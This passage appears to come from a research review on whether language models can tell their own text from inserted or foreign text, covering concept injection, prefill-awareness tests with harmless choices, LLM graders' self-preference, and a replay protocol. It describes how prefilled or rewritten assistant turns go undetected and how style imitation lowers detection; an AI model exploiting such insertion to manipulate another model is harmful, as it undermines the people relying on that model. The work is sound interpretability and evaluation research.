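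A mechanism that detects only that something is unusual could not check a reply against a plan, because the check needs the plan's content. In Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words, the content mattered, since the effect depended on injecting the matching word. The two findings can both be true if the tasks use different mechanisms, as the difference in layers suggests. Lederman and Mahowald asked about injected thoughts, not about whether the model had meant a word, so their experiments don't refute Lindsey's result. That result could still have the other explanation, that the vector changes how the network processes the sentence.

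One of their experiments did put a word the model hadn't written in its turn. Where the model would normally acknowledge the instructions with "Ok.", the researchers prefilled a word such as "Bread." When they injected no concept vector, both models still denied any injected thought on every trial, so the models did not infer an injection from strange text in their own turn. When the researchers injected the concept that matched the prefilled word, the prefill raised the rate at which Qwen named the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate at which it detected the injection by up to 11.4. The researchers didn't ask the models who had written "Bread.", so the denials don't show that the models took the word for their own.

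Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, argue in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the detection of injected thoughts is not an artifact. They report moderate detection rates with no false positives across a variety of prompts, and find that the ability comes mainly from post-training. They also find that detection relies on computation spread over many directions in the hidden states, rather than on any single direction. Removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, so standard tests may underestimate what a model can detect.

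This answers the suggestion that every such report comes from a simple push toward answering "yes". It doesn't settle whether models use a stored plan to judge authorship, because a network can detect a disturbance that researchers have added to its states even if it doesn't compare its ordinary replies with what it was going to say.

### Replaying the plan

The intention view is compatible with the argument that the same tokens give the same states. The plan is part of the hidden states at the prompt, so an exact replay of "Get a dog." rebuilds the same preference for dogs, even though the model is not writing the text this time. At later positions, the model then compares the same plan with the same words and gets the same result.

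The plan therefore does not record who produced the reply. If a person makes up "Get a dog.", the words fit the plan as well as the model's own sample did. A model can also depart from its plan by chance. In the toy example, the model names a rabbit in one reply out of ten, and the person who chooses evenly does so in one out of three. A network that labeled every reply about rabbits as someone else's would correctly label a third of the person's replies, miss the rest, and mislabel a tenth of its own.

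Researchers could look for such errors by sampling many replies at a high temperature and asking the model whether it meant each one. If the model compares its words with a plan, it should deny that it meant its unlikely choices more often than its likely ones, even though nobody has edited the text. The researchers would need to compare replies of similar quality, because a high temperature also produces clumsy sentences that the model might reject for their style.

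Deleting earlier reasoning should cause errors too. Suppose the model reasons that the user lives in a small flat and answers "Get a rabbit." The latest states favor rabbits while it writes the answer. If software then removes the reasoning, the only plan left in the cache is the one at the end of the question, which favors dogs. If the model is then asked whether it meant its answer, it would compare the answer with this outdated plan, and might say that it didn't mean words it had chosen with near certainty.

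Lindsey's injections are the same kind of exception already described for steering. If someone replays the conversation without the vector, the original plan returns, and the model again tends to call the word an accident.

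## Whether models can tell their own text from other text

An exact replay leaves no trace of who produced the tokens, so a model can recognize its own text only by the text's characteristics and how well it fits the context. A model that receives one of its old replies in a new conversation cannot remember writing it and has to infer where it came from. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution".

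Researchers look for this ability in a model's hidden states, behavior and explicit answers, and these can give different results. A probe may find a difference that the model never uses. A model may continue its own text more confidently, as G. and Lindsey found, or rate it more leniently, as Khullar and colleagues found, and still be unable to say whether it wrote the text. If a model reliably answers correctly, however, its hidden states must contain the information, because the network computes the answer from them.

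### Pairs of texts, single texts and a "self" vector

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models could recognize summaries they had written earlier. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of these models, including the small Llama-2-7b-chat, could do so without extra training. Models are much better at picking their own text from a pair than at judging whether they wrote a single text. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of computer code, reports that Panickssery's team found near-chance results on single texts for every model except GPT-4.

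A model can recognize its own text more easily in a pair because it only has to rank the two texts. Suppose its internal evidence of authorship is 3 for a summary it wrote and 2 for one a person wrote, and it says it wrote a text only when the evidence is above 4. It would choose correctly between the two, but it would deny writing either if it received them separately.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) extended the work to hidden states. According to Zhou and colleagues, the pair found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognized its own text in a variety of tasks, while the base model did poorly. The pair also extracted a "self-recognition" vector. Steering along it made the model claim it had written a text, and steering the opposite way made the model deny it, regardless of who had written the text, so adding the vector did not make the model's answers more accurate.

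Whether models can recognize their own text matters in practice because developers use models to grade answers. These graders tend to favor their own answers, as Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Know Thyself?*, and one possible reason is that they recognize them. In the perplexity account, associated with Wataoka and colleagues (2024), a grader prefers text that is easy for it to predict, whoever wrote it, so it doesn't need to recognize its own answers. In the pet example, the model that favors dogs would prefer "Get a dog." even if a person had written it and the model had written "Get a rabbit." Over many answers, the model would still prefer its own text more often if that text was usually easier for it to predict.

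### Ten models and their own writing

Bai and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The texts were creative pieces, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged whether it had written each text and, in a separate task, picked the writer from a list of all ten.

Average accuracy on the yes-or-no task was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Both figures are below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no", since it wrote only a tenth of the texts. But this comparison says little about recognition. A model that answers "yes" at random to a share y of the texts has an expected accuracy of

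0.1y + 0.9(1 − y) = 0.9 − 0.8y

A model guessing at random would score 72.3% if it claimed 22% of the texts as its own, and 11.4%, the lowest score of any model, if it claimed 98%. Accuracy in this task therefore depends mostly on how often a model says "yes".

Other measures give clearer evidence of failure. The F1 score combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims as its own. Claiming every text would give an F1 score of 18%, and none of the ten models reached 30%. When the models picked an author from the list, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. On the long texts, 97.7% of their choices named a GPT or Claude model, although these models wrote only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, and six of the ten models never named themselves.

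Some of the models' written reasoning concerned matters other than the text. In one case, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because it was unsure and claiming authorship seemed unwise. In another, it reasoned that GPT-5 couldn't be the writer because OpenAI had not released that model yet. A model without information about its own name can't identify itself by picking that name from a list, even if its writing is distinctive.

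*Style, Not Self* reports similar results for code, using five models and three sets of programming tasks. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of a model's own programs that it labels as its own and the share of other programs that it labels as not its own. Random answers score 50% on average, regardless of how often they are "yes". The 15 results ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%, and only two, both for Grok, remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. In the highest result, Grok labeled 89% of its own programs as its own, but also 72% of other models' programs. GPT-5 labeled none of 1,668 programs as its own and gave no answer for 5% to 10% of them, usually stating that it could not know.

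### What classifiers find in hidden states

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models summarize 8,192 short BBC news articles in one or two sentences each. They trained a linear classifier to separate each model's summaries from the BBC's, rather than asking the models to do so. The classifier's input was the hidden states of one layer, averaged over all tokens in a summary. They also tried to separate the summaries by perplexity alone, assuming that a model would predict its own summaries more easily.

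The table gives the AUROC, for which 50% is chance. The prompt contains the article.

| Model | Hidden states, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt | Perplexity, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.99% | 32.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 47.9% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.0% | 47.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.6% | 52.3% | 97.1% |

With the prompt, the hidden states gave at least 99.8% for every model. Perplexity failed only without the prompt, probably because whether text is on-policy depends on its context. With the article, the model can predict the names and events in both summaries, so differences in wording account for more of the surprise. Without it, the names and events are surprising whoever wrote the summary, which can hide the differences in wording. Ministral's figure is below chance because the BBC's summaries were easier for it to predict than its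 own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest this may be because the BBC's summaries overlap with its training data.

These results also suggest a test of the perplexity account of self-preference. A grader normally has the question as well as the answers, and perplexity then separates a model's text from human text almost as well as the hidden states do. A preference for the model's own answers could therefore come from either source. Grading without the question could distinguish them. If the preference remained when perplexity no longer differed between the model's text and human text, perplexity could not explain it.

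The 99% figure does not show that the states identify a model's text as its own. All the other summaries came from the BBC, so the classifier could have learned to recognize machine writing in general, or the BBC's style. Separating Llama's summaries from Ministral's would be a more direct test of self-recognition.

In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues compared texts written by two copies of the same model, each steered with a different random vector. They then ran the finished texts through the model and trained a classifier to tell which copy had written each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score for whole texts was 99.1%. Only the text carried over from the writing run to the reading run, so the words alone can carry detectable information about the states that produced them. However, the researchers had deliberately added the differences between the copies and chosen their strength.

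Zhou and colleagues compared a model's text with human text and text from other models. They showed three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. On average, the models answered correctly 39% to 49% of the time. The researchers also recorded the final-layer state at the last token of each prompt. Using 400 texts of each kind, they computed the main directions in which these states varied, separately for the model's own text and the other text. They then classified each new text by which set of directions captured more of its state, and edited the state so that the model gave the corresponding answer.

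| Source of the other texts | Qwen's accuracy | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% | 99.5% |
| ChatGPT | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| A DeepSeek model | 46.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama | 31.9% | 65.7% |

The edited answers follow the classifier's decision, so they show what researchers can extract from Qwen's states rather than a new ability of Qwen. Almost all the information was about how Qwen's text differs from text by people or ChatGPT. Qwen's states were only moderately useful for telling its text from Llama's.

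The same method separated Llama-3.1-8B's own text from human text only 67% of the time, whereas Ardoin and colleagues got an AUROC of 99% with a model of that name. The two measures are not directly comparable, and the texts differed. Ardoin and colleagues also averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one. A low score from one classifier therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

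### From hidden states to answers

Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to information lost when the network turns its final hidden state into probabilities, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. The softmax discards only a constant added to all the scores, and a vocabulary has many more entries than a hidden state has numbers, so the full set of probabilities can preserve nearly everything in the state. But the answer depends on only two of those probabilities, the ones for "Yes" and "No". If the direction in the hidden state that raises "Yes" relative to "No" differs from the direction that separates the model's own text from other text, the answer will be wrong even when the probabilities preserve all the information.

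Laubrock's *Represented but misread* examines that possibility in more detail and cites the study above under its later title, *From Implicit to Explicit*. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. The texts were chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. GPT and Claude models had written the AI versions, so none of the tested models was judging its own text.

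Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with median scores, converted to AUROC, of about 0.83 for the chat messages, 0.97 for the newspaper segments and above 0.99 for the summaries. But a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs did about as well or better, scoring 0.89 on the chat messages and at least 0.99 on the rest. The probes may therefore have detected little more than ordinary differences in vocabulary and style.

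The models used this information poorly when they answered. Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, so a model that always said "human" could still show some sensitivity. Many results were close to chance, and some were well below it. For post-trained Qwen3 on the newspaper segments, the AUROC was about 0.24, which means that human texts usually got a higher score for "AI" than AI texts did. A general reluctance to say "AI" can't cause this, because it would lower the scores of all texts and leave their order unchanged.

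Post-training made models worse on average at telling their own text from other text. Their sensitivity (d′), the distance between the two kinds of text in standard deviations, fell by 0.34. For a model that starts slightly above chance, this is roughly a drop in AUROC from 0.60 to 0.50. All six model families declined on average, but 4 of the 18 comparisons showed no decline. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the drop on the textbook summaries occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

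Most post-trained models took long words, nouns and adjectives in the chat messages as signs of AI. These cues were misleading in this collection, where the AI messages imitated a private group chat and the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated picture of AI writing as formal and elaborate, but the study can't test this directly.

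Laubrock showed that a model can learn to use the information by adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a small fine-tuning set for OLMo 2. The AUROC of the model's answers rose to about 0.94 on the newspaper segments, compared with 0.48 after training with random labels, but fell to about 0.34 on the chat messages. Word-frequency classifiers trained on similar news also got the chat messages backward. Features that indicate AI writing in one genre can indicate human writing in another, so a probe that succeeds on one collection may not have found a general representation of authorship.

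### Llama and its personas

The post-trained Llama-3.1-70B does much better than these smaller models when asked about single texts. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, gave it one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind, and measured the probability that it would answer "Me" when asked who wrote them. The probability was between 0.85 and 0.88 for its own summaries sampled at temperatures up to 1, but fell sharply at temperatures of 2.5 or higher. It was close to zero for human summaries and famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare.

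Llama's output entropy was very low on the famous passages, so it doesn't simply claim as its own any text that makes its next predictions confident. It also claimed its base model's summaries about as readily as its own. G. suggests that Llama recognized these as something it could have written, but the results would look the same if Llama claimed any plain summary that seemed machine-written. The paper also states that Llama can distinguish its text from that of other language models, but this shouldn't be read too broadly, because Llama claimed the base model's summaries.

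G. then had Llama write summaries as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. In its default assistant role, Llama claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, although it had written both. Its answers therefore depended on whether the text suited its current role.

For the default assistant, the following difference predicted these answers well:

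ΔH = H(assistant, text) − H(persona, text)

H is Llama's average output entropy over the summary's tokens, calculated first with Llama as the default assistant and then as the persona that wrote the summary. The greater the difference between the two values, the less often the assistant claimed to have written the summary, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas.

The rule did not carry over to unusual personas. When Llama played the pirate, it identified the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but when it played the dragon, it identified the pirate's as its own with a probability of 0.30. For such personas, the best predictor of whether Llama would identify a text as its own was how much lower its entropy on the text was in its current role than as the default assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the baseline, and the default assistant ranked among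 the three best baselines for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.

G. interprets this as a likelihood ratio test, in which the network would compare the text's probability under the current persona with its probability under the assistant. A dragon's summary is much more probable from a pirate than from the assistant, so the pirate would claim it. The evidence is indirect because it is correlational and uses output entropy, whereas such a test would use how surprising the text itself is. The account also can't explain why the default assistant denies writing memorized passages, because it gives the assistant nothing to compare itself with.

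### Harmless preferences in the model's own turn

In the tests above, the model judged text that someone presented to it. Wang and colleagues tested prefill awareness, which is whether a model notices that someone inserted text into its own turn. A model that stops after a harmful prefill may be refusing the content without noticing the insertion, so the researchers used harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster video games. They started with 1,527 questions, each in seven phrasings, and kept a question for a particular model only if that model made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

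They then inserted text that argued for one of the options. Some insertions were the start of a chain of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, some were roughly the first 25 words of an answer, and the rest were a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. In the basic version of the test, the model had written the inserted text itself when separately asked to argue for that option. The text was therefore in the model's own style, although the model hadn't produced it in that conversation.

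Wang and colleagues measured detection by asking the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, without letting it reason first. They measured resistance by whether its final choice differed from the inserted one. When the inserted text went against its usual preference, Opus 4.5 detected insertions with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on the kind of insertion. It never said its genuine replies were inserted, so a balanced accuracy of 68% means it detected about 35% of the insertions. Four of the eight models detected almost none.

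Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Opus 4.5 often showed one without the other.

| Inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

A model can return to its usual preference for independent games after an inserted argument for blockbusters without knowing who wrote the argument. In Opus 4.5, inserting text that opposed the model's preference multiplied the odds of this kind of resistance by about 32, but the odds of detecting the insertion by only 1.7. Having another model rephrase the insertion multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little effect on resistance. Rephrasing had an even larger effect on detection in two other Claude models but none in Gemini 3 Flash, so models differ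 in the cues they use.

Detection accuracy also depends on how the researchers ask. In one condition, letting Opus 4.5 reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. A question that didn't mention prefill attacks lowered accuracy in every condition. When Opus 4.5 explained why it judged that the start of an answer wasn't its own, it cited a mismatch in voice in 77% of its explanations and content in 57%, such as a claim to enjoy a taste, which an AI can't experience. These explanations may not describe how the network reached its verdict, but both cues are available in the text.

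In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models identical conversations from two public datasets, after replacing some of the assistant's turns with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. Because every model received the same conversations, it had generally written neither the original turns nor the replacements. The test therefore measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't belong, which it could do by comparing that turn with the rest of the conversation. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

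Results for longer transcripts were less stable. Opus 4.5 recognized its own work well in coding tasks but was near chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Cues such as task success and hidden formatting tags also affected the models' answers.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare a model's text with different kinds of other text. Most tests of hidden states easily separated human text from a model's own, and Llama-3.1-70B labeled human text as not its own. Text from similar models was much harder to separate, as Qwen's results with Llama's text show. All the other texts in the study by Bai and colleagues came from such models, so the failures it reports don't contradict the AUROC of 99% for summaries by people. Assistants may also resemble one another because developers train them partly on other models' output, as Apertus's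 developers did.

Results also depend on how the model is asked. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the German chat messages, some of which they had written. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Opus at most 14%. But Opus's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so the ratings contained information that its yes-or-no answers lacked. The models had written these messages in the style of students, and G.'s results suggest that a default assistant tends to deny having written text that its network produced in another voice.

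Post-training may also seem to help in one study and hurt in another because the studies asked different questions. Laubrock notes that Ackerman and Panickssery found that post-training gave a model the ability to recognize its own text, while in *Represented but misread* it weakened judgments of whether an AI wrote a text. Post-training may give a model a recognizable style of its own without teaching it what AI text in general looks like. A pattern search of the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 found none that asked whether an AI wrote a text.

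A model's ability to recognize its own text also depends on whether it has the original context. Perplexity separated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from the BBC's almost perfectly when the article was included, but not at all without it. A model judging a reply in its own turn usually has the question too, so it can check how likely it would have been to write that reply, while a model judging an isolated text has to rely on style and content.

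Newer models may also be better at stating who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the latest models can identify a human or AI author from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and of 17% of those that didn't. Like self-recognition, naming a human reviewer requires a model to use the features of a text to make an explicit claim about its author, which many models in the 2025 studies failed to do.

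## How to test the question by feeding outputs back

Studies of self-recognition are hard to compare because they often change the writer, the context and the role tags together. Researchers can change one of these at a time by saving a model's reply and feeding it back as new input.

### Eight conditions

Suppose a model has answered "Which pet should I get?" with a paragraph recommending a dog, and a researcher has saved the tokens. The table lists eight ways to give the model this paragraph or a substitute. The last three columns show whether, under each view, the model should still treat the text as its own, for instance by keeping its output entropy as low as in the original run.

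| Condition | Held fixed | Changed | Text view | Label view | Intention view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | All tokens and their order | Nothing in the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply moved to the user's turn | Question and reply | Role tags | Yes, unless the move makes it more surprising | No | Less so, if part of the plan forms at the assistant's tag |
| Reply without its prompt | Reply and assistant's tags | Question removed | Less so | Yes | No |
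| Reply after a different prompt | Reply and tags | Question | Less so, if it is more surprising | Yes | No, if the new plan differs |
| Another model's reply in the assistant's turn | Question and tags | Writer and words | Less so, if it is more surprising | Yes | Yes, if it fits the plan |
| Paraphrase of the reply | Question, tags and meaning | Wording | Less so | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral prefix before the question | Question, reply and tags | Every token's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
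| Cache patched after the reply | All tokens and tags | Stored keys and values at the question | Yes | Yes | No |

The no-difference view has no column because it makes the same prediction for every row. It predicts that the states can change only if the network's input or computation changes, so they must match in an exact replay and may differ in every other row. Shiller's stronger claim, that a model treats text in both turns alike, also predicts "yes" when the reply moves to the user's turn.

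Most rows aren't enough on their own to decide between the views. If the model treats another model's reply differently from its own, that counts against the label view, but the other model may have recommended a cat in unfamiliar words, so the text and intention views could both explain it. A paraphrase separates those two views because it changes the wording but still recommends a dog. The replies also need to be fairly long, because another model might well write "Get a dog." too, and feeding that in would be an exact replay.

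### Exact replay and the noise floor

All four views predict the same states in an exact replay, so any difference must come from rounding or a software bug. This difference is the noise floor, and a smaller difference in another condition means little. If a reply's output entropy typically differs by 0.003 nats between the original run and its replay, a change of 0.002 nats after moving that reply to the user's turn isn't evidence for the label view.

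Rounding errors should also mostly cancel out over many replies. If entropy is consistently higher in the replay, the researcher should suspect that the input has changed. Wang and colleagues found such a change while studying prefill awareness. In one of their setups, Inspect, a framework for testing models, added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags were visible only in the raw requests to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as evidence of who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed the results. Comparing the saved input with the reloaded input would have revealed the tags before any model judged the text.

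Without a replay, researchers can easily mistake an effect of the text for an effect of generating it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They measured how closely the similarities between its hidden states matched a vision model's similarities between the images. The match was 0.410 for states averaged over the generated tokens and 0.184 for states averaged over the prompt. They conclude that generated states are not a simple extension of prompt states.

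But the generated tokens were also 128 tokens of text about the scene. If someone had typed the same text after the same caption, the states and the score would have been the same apart from rounding. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. The researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply, and the match rose sharply there even though the model had not chosen those words.

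### Removing or replacing the prompt

Suppose a model answers a question with a paragraph about dogs, and a researcher saves the hidden states as it writes. The researcher then runs the same paragraph through the model without the question and finds very different states. Authorship can't explain the difference, because the model wrote the text in both cases. The model has less context the second time, so words such as "dog" are harder to predict.

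To learn anything about authorship, the researcher would have to remove the prompt before other writers' replies too, and check whether the predictability of the model's own reply changes more. Even that result would be ambiguous, because a model's own reply usually fits the prompt better and its predictability may therefore depend more on the prompt.

*EMTeC* (2024), a dataset of people's eye movements while reading machine-generated texts, includes an early use of this condition. For each text, it provides surprisal and entropy values from ten language models, calculated both with and without the prompt.

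Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, replaced the prompt instead of removing it. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of every token. They then fed the same token IDs back after a different prompt and recorded the probabilities again. Some of the new prompts asked for a poem with different wording, while others presented a poem and asked the model to rate it or give an opinion on it. The table shows how much the probability of a token changed on average.

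| Original and new prompt | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| "Please write a poem" and "I would like you to write a poem", in either order | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Other pairs of requests to write a poem | 0.019 to 0.024 |
| A request to write a poem and a request to judge one | 0.028 to 0.040 |

The reworded requests are needed to tell how much of the change comes from altering the prompt at all, and the choice of rewording affects the result. In the first experiment, a request to rate the poem had about 3.5 times the effect of a close paraphrase, but the ratio was 1.8 when the researchers averaged over all the prompts. In four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 1.5 to 2.1.

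The effect was largest at the start of the poem. In the curve that Marklová and colleagues fitted to their first experiment, the average change after a request to rate the poem fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth, by which point the poem itself supplied much of the context. Averaging over a long reply can therefore hide an early difference.

Marklová and colleagues interpret their result as a difference between producing and perceiving text. But they never varied who wrote the text, so the result shows only that the model's predictions depend on context. A poem is a natural response to a request for a poem, but the researchers kept the same turn structure when they asked for a rating, so the poem seems to have appeared where the rating should have been. The text view predicts larger changes for such an odd response, whether or not the model produces and perceives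 text in separate ways. Feeding another model's poems through the same prompts would show whether the effect differs for the model's own poems.

They also measured changes in probability rather than in surprise, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens. When a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, its surprise rises by 0.12 nats. When it falls from 0.01 to 0.001, a change of only 0.009, its surprise rises by 2.30 nats. A study of how models respond to unexpected text should report surprise as well.

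### Paraphrasing the reply

A paraphrase should preserve the content of the plan while changing the wording, but the paraphraser also adds its own style. If another model paraphrases the paragraph about dogs and the first model then treats it as foreign, the first model may be responding to the other model's style rather than to the loss of its own.

Researchers can reduce this problem by paraphrasing every text in the comparison with the same tool. When Ardoin and colleagues used a separate program to paraphrase the texts from their two steered copies of Llama, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 89.3%, so much of the signal did not depend on the exact words. In a related test with human text, their detector did slightly worse when they paraphrased the human text too, because paraphrasing made the human text look more like the steered model's.

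A researcher could also ask the model to paraphrase its own reply. The paraphrase would be in the model's own style, but the model would have written it in response to a different request. Comparing it with another model's paraphrase of the same reply would help separate style from content. If the model accepted both, that would support the intention view, while the text view predicts that the other model's version would seem more foreign. Researchers can also make inserted text imitate the model's style. When Wang and colleagues did this using examples of a model's own responses, the model was less likely to report that someone had inserted the text.

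### The prefix-shift test

In a second blog post, kindgracekind proposes a test for whether a model recognizes inserted text from the words alone or by comparing them with its earlier expectations. The test shifts the reply's position without changing its words. The model can generate the reply after an extra prefix, such as a few spaces, which the researcher removes before testing. Alternatively, the researcher can add a prefix after generation. If the model then becomes worse at detecting inserted tokens, it may have been comparing the words with its earlier expectations.

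This test has a weakness because a replay recomputes the network's predictions from the new input. The shift can only make the new predictions slightly different, and can't break a link with the original ones. Llama and Qwen models also encode position so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. A prefix before the question moves every later token by the same amount, so the distances between the question and the reply stay the same.

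The condition is still useful as a second control because it shows how much an unimportant change to the input affects each measure. Moving a model's own reply and another model's reply to the user's turn may reduce the apparent difference between them. If adding a prefix of a few spaces reduces it just as much, the researcher shouldn't attribute the effect of the move to the label. The prefix should come after the special token that opens the sequence, since models often direct a large share of their attention to the first position.

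Adding a prefix also makes the context slightly different from the one in which the model wrote the reply. To control for this, the researcher can generate half the replies with the prefix and half without it, then feed each set back with and without it. Subtracting the results for the two matched cases from those for the two mismatched cases removes the prefix's general effect and any general difference between the two sets of replies.

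### Two models and each other's text

The same subtraction works for two models. Model A and model B each answer the same prompts, and each then reads both sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Write m(A, B) for the average output entropy when A reads B's answers, and so on. The statistic is

D = m(A, B) + m(B, A) − m(A, A) − m(B, B)

Suppose each average is a sum of a baseline, an amount c for the reader's general lack of confidence, an amount d for the difficulty of the text, and an extra amount s when the reader did not write the text. Then

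D = (c_A + d_B + s) + (c_B + d_A + s) − (c_A + d_A) − (c_B + d_B) = 2s

The baseline, each reader's confidence and each text's difficulty cancel, because each is added as many times as it is subtracted. This leaves twice the average increase in entropy for text by the other model.

In this invented example, the baseline is 0.50 nats, B is 0.15 nats less confident than A, B's answers are 0.25 nats harder, and the other model's text adds 0.05 nats.

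| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A reads | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B reads | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A researcher who tested only A would find a gap of 0.30 nats in favor of its own text and overestimate the effect sixfold. A researcher who tested only B would find a gap of 0.20 nats in favor of A's text and might conclude that B doesn't respond to its own text. The statistic is 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.10, and half of that is the true value, 0.05.

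Wang, Isola and Cheung found a case in which it mattered which model wrote the text. They had Qwen3-14B and the weaker OLMo3-7B-Think each process both models' descriptions of scenes. OLMo's hidden states matched the vision model's better on Qwen's descriptions than on its own, which were sometimes inaccurate. For example, OLMo wrote that a power station in Dublin was in Canada. Qwen also did better on Qwen's descriptions, so if the researchers had tested only Qwen, they could have mistaken some of the advantage of a better description for an advantage of reading its own.

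G. and Lindsey used this design with five models. Each had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so D must be positive for all ten pairs. The result was the same when they instructed all five models to write and read as a pirate, and then as a scientist, so the effect doesn't depend on the default assistant's tone. G. applied the same design within a single model, with personas as the readers and writers.

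A positive D can still mislead when the measure is average surprise. If both models sample at temperature 1, D is the sum of the KL divergences between them in each direction, so it is positive for any two models that write differently. Output entropy and measures of the hidden states are not guaranteed to give a positive D, so a positive result on them is more informative.

The cancellation also requires the effects to be additive. Suppose harder text raises B's entropy only half as much as A's, and neither model responds to authorship. A's entropy might be 0.50 nats on its own answers and 0.80 on B's, while B's entropy is 0.60 on A's answers and 0.75 on its own. These invented values give a D of 0.15, larger than in the example with a real effect. By also testing both models on easy and difficult texts from several other writers, the researcher could measure how differently they respond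 to difficulty and correct for it.

Even a sound positive result shows only that each model responds differently to its own text than to the other model's. As kindgracekind notes about swapping two models, this could be because a model is more familiar with its own style. Distinguishing familiarity from an effect of the plan or the label requires the other conditions.

### A protocol for an open-weight model

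The following steps combine these conditions and require two post-trained models with downloadable weights, plus software that can return hidden states. G. and Lindsey found almost no entropy difference at about 2 billion parameters, so very small models are a poor choice.

1. Collect a few hundred varied prompts and split them before looking at any results. Ardoin and colleagues used 70% of the prompts for training their classifier of steered text, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. All replies to a prompt, and all altered versions of them, must stay in the same part. Otherwise, a probe could learn the topic of a prompt in training and recognize it in the test.

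2. Have each model answer every prompt once at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. Save the token IDs of the whole input and reply, including role tags, along with the software versions and settings. Use one question and one reply. In longer conversations, a model's early answers can influence the user's later messages, as happened with the automated user in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, and the two models would then have different prompts.

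3. Turn each saved reply into text and tokenize it again. Keep the prompt only if both models' replies return their original IDs. Otherwise, a model might read its own replies with an unusual division into tokens and the other model's with the standard division, and it could tell them apart by that alone. If the two models use different tokenizers, divide total surprise and total entropy by the number of characters instead of tokens.

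4. Run an exact replay of each reply and compare it with the original run to find the noise floor. Anderson gives a useful rule for lining up positions. If the prompt has P tokens and counting starts at zero, the last prompt token is at position P − 1, and the first token of the reply is at position P. The probabilities for that first token come from position P − 1. Being off by one would assign each token's surprise to its neighbor.

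5. Prepare the other conditions from the saved tokens, and compute all their states in a prompt pass with the same precision and batch size. Use the replay as the baseline for comparisons, not the states saved during decoding, to avoid differences in rounding. Reading is also cheaper than writing. On Ardoin and colleagues' hardware, collecting the hidden states for a text took 21% of the time needed to generate it.

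6. Compute the measures in the table below at each token of the reply, then average them over the reply and over short ranges of positions, such as tokens 1 to 10. The early averages matter because the influence of the prompt can fade as the reply continues.

7. Choose the layers with the training and settings prompts only. The middle layer is a reasonable start, since Ardoin and colleagues used layers near the middle, but they found that their classifier of human and model text worked almost equally well in every layer after the first. Choosing the layer with the largest effect in the test data would exaggerate the result.

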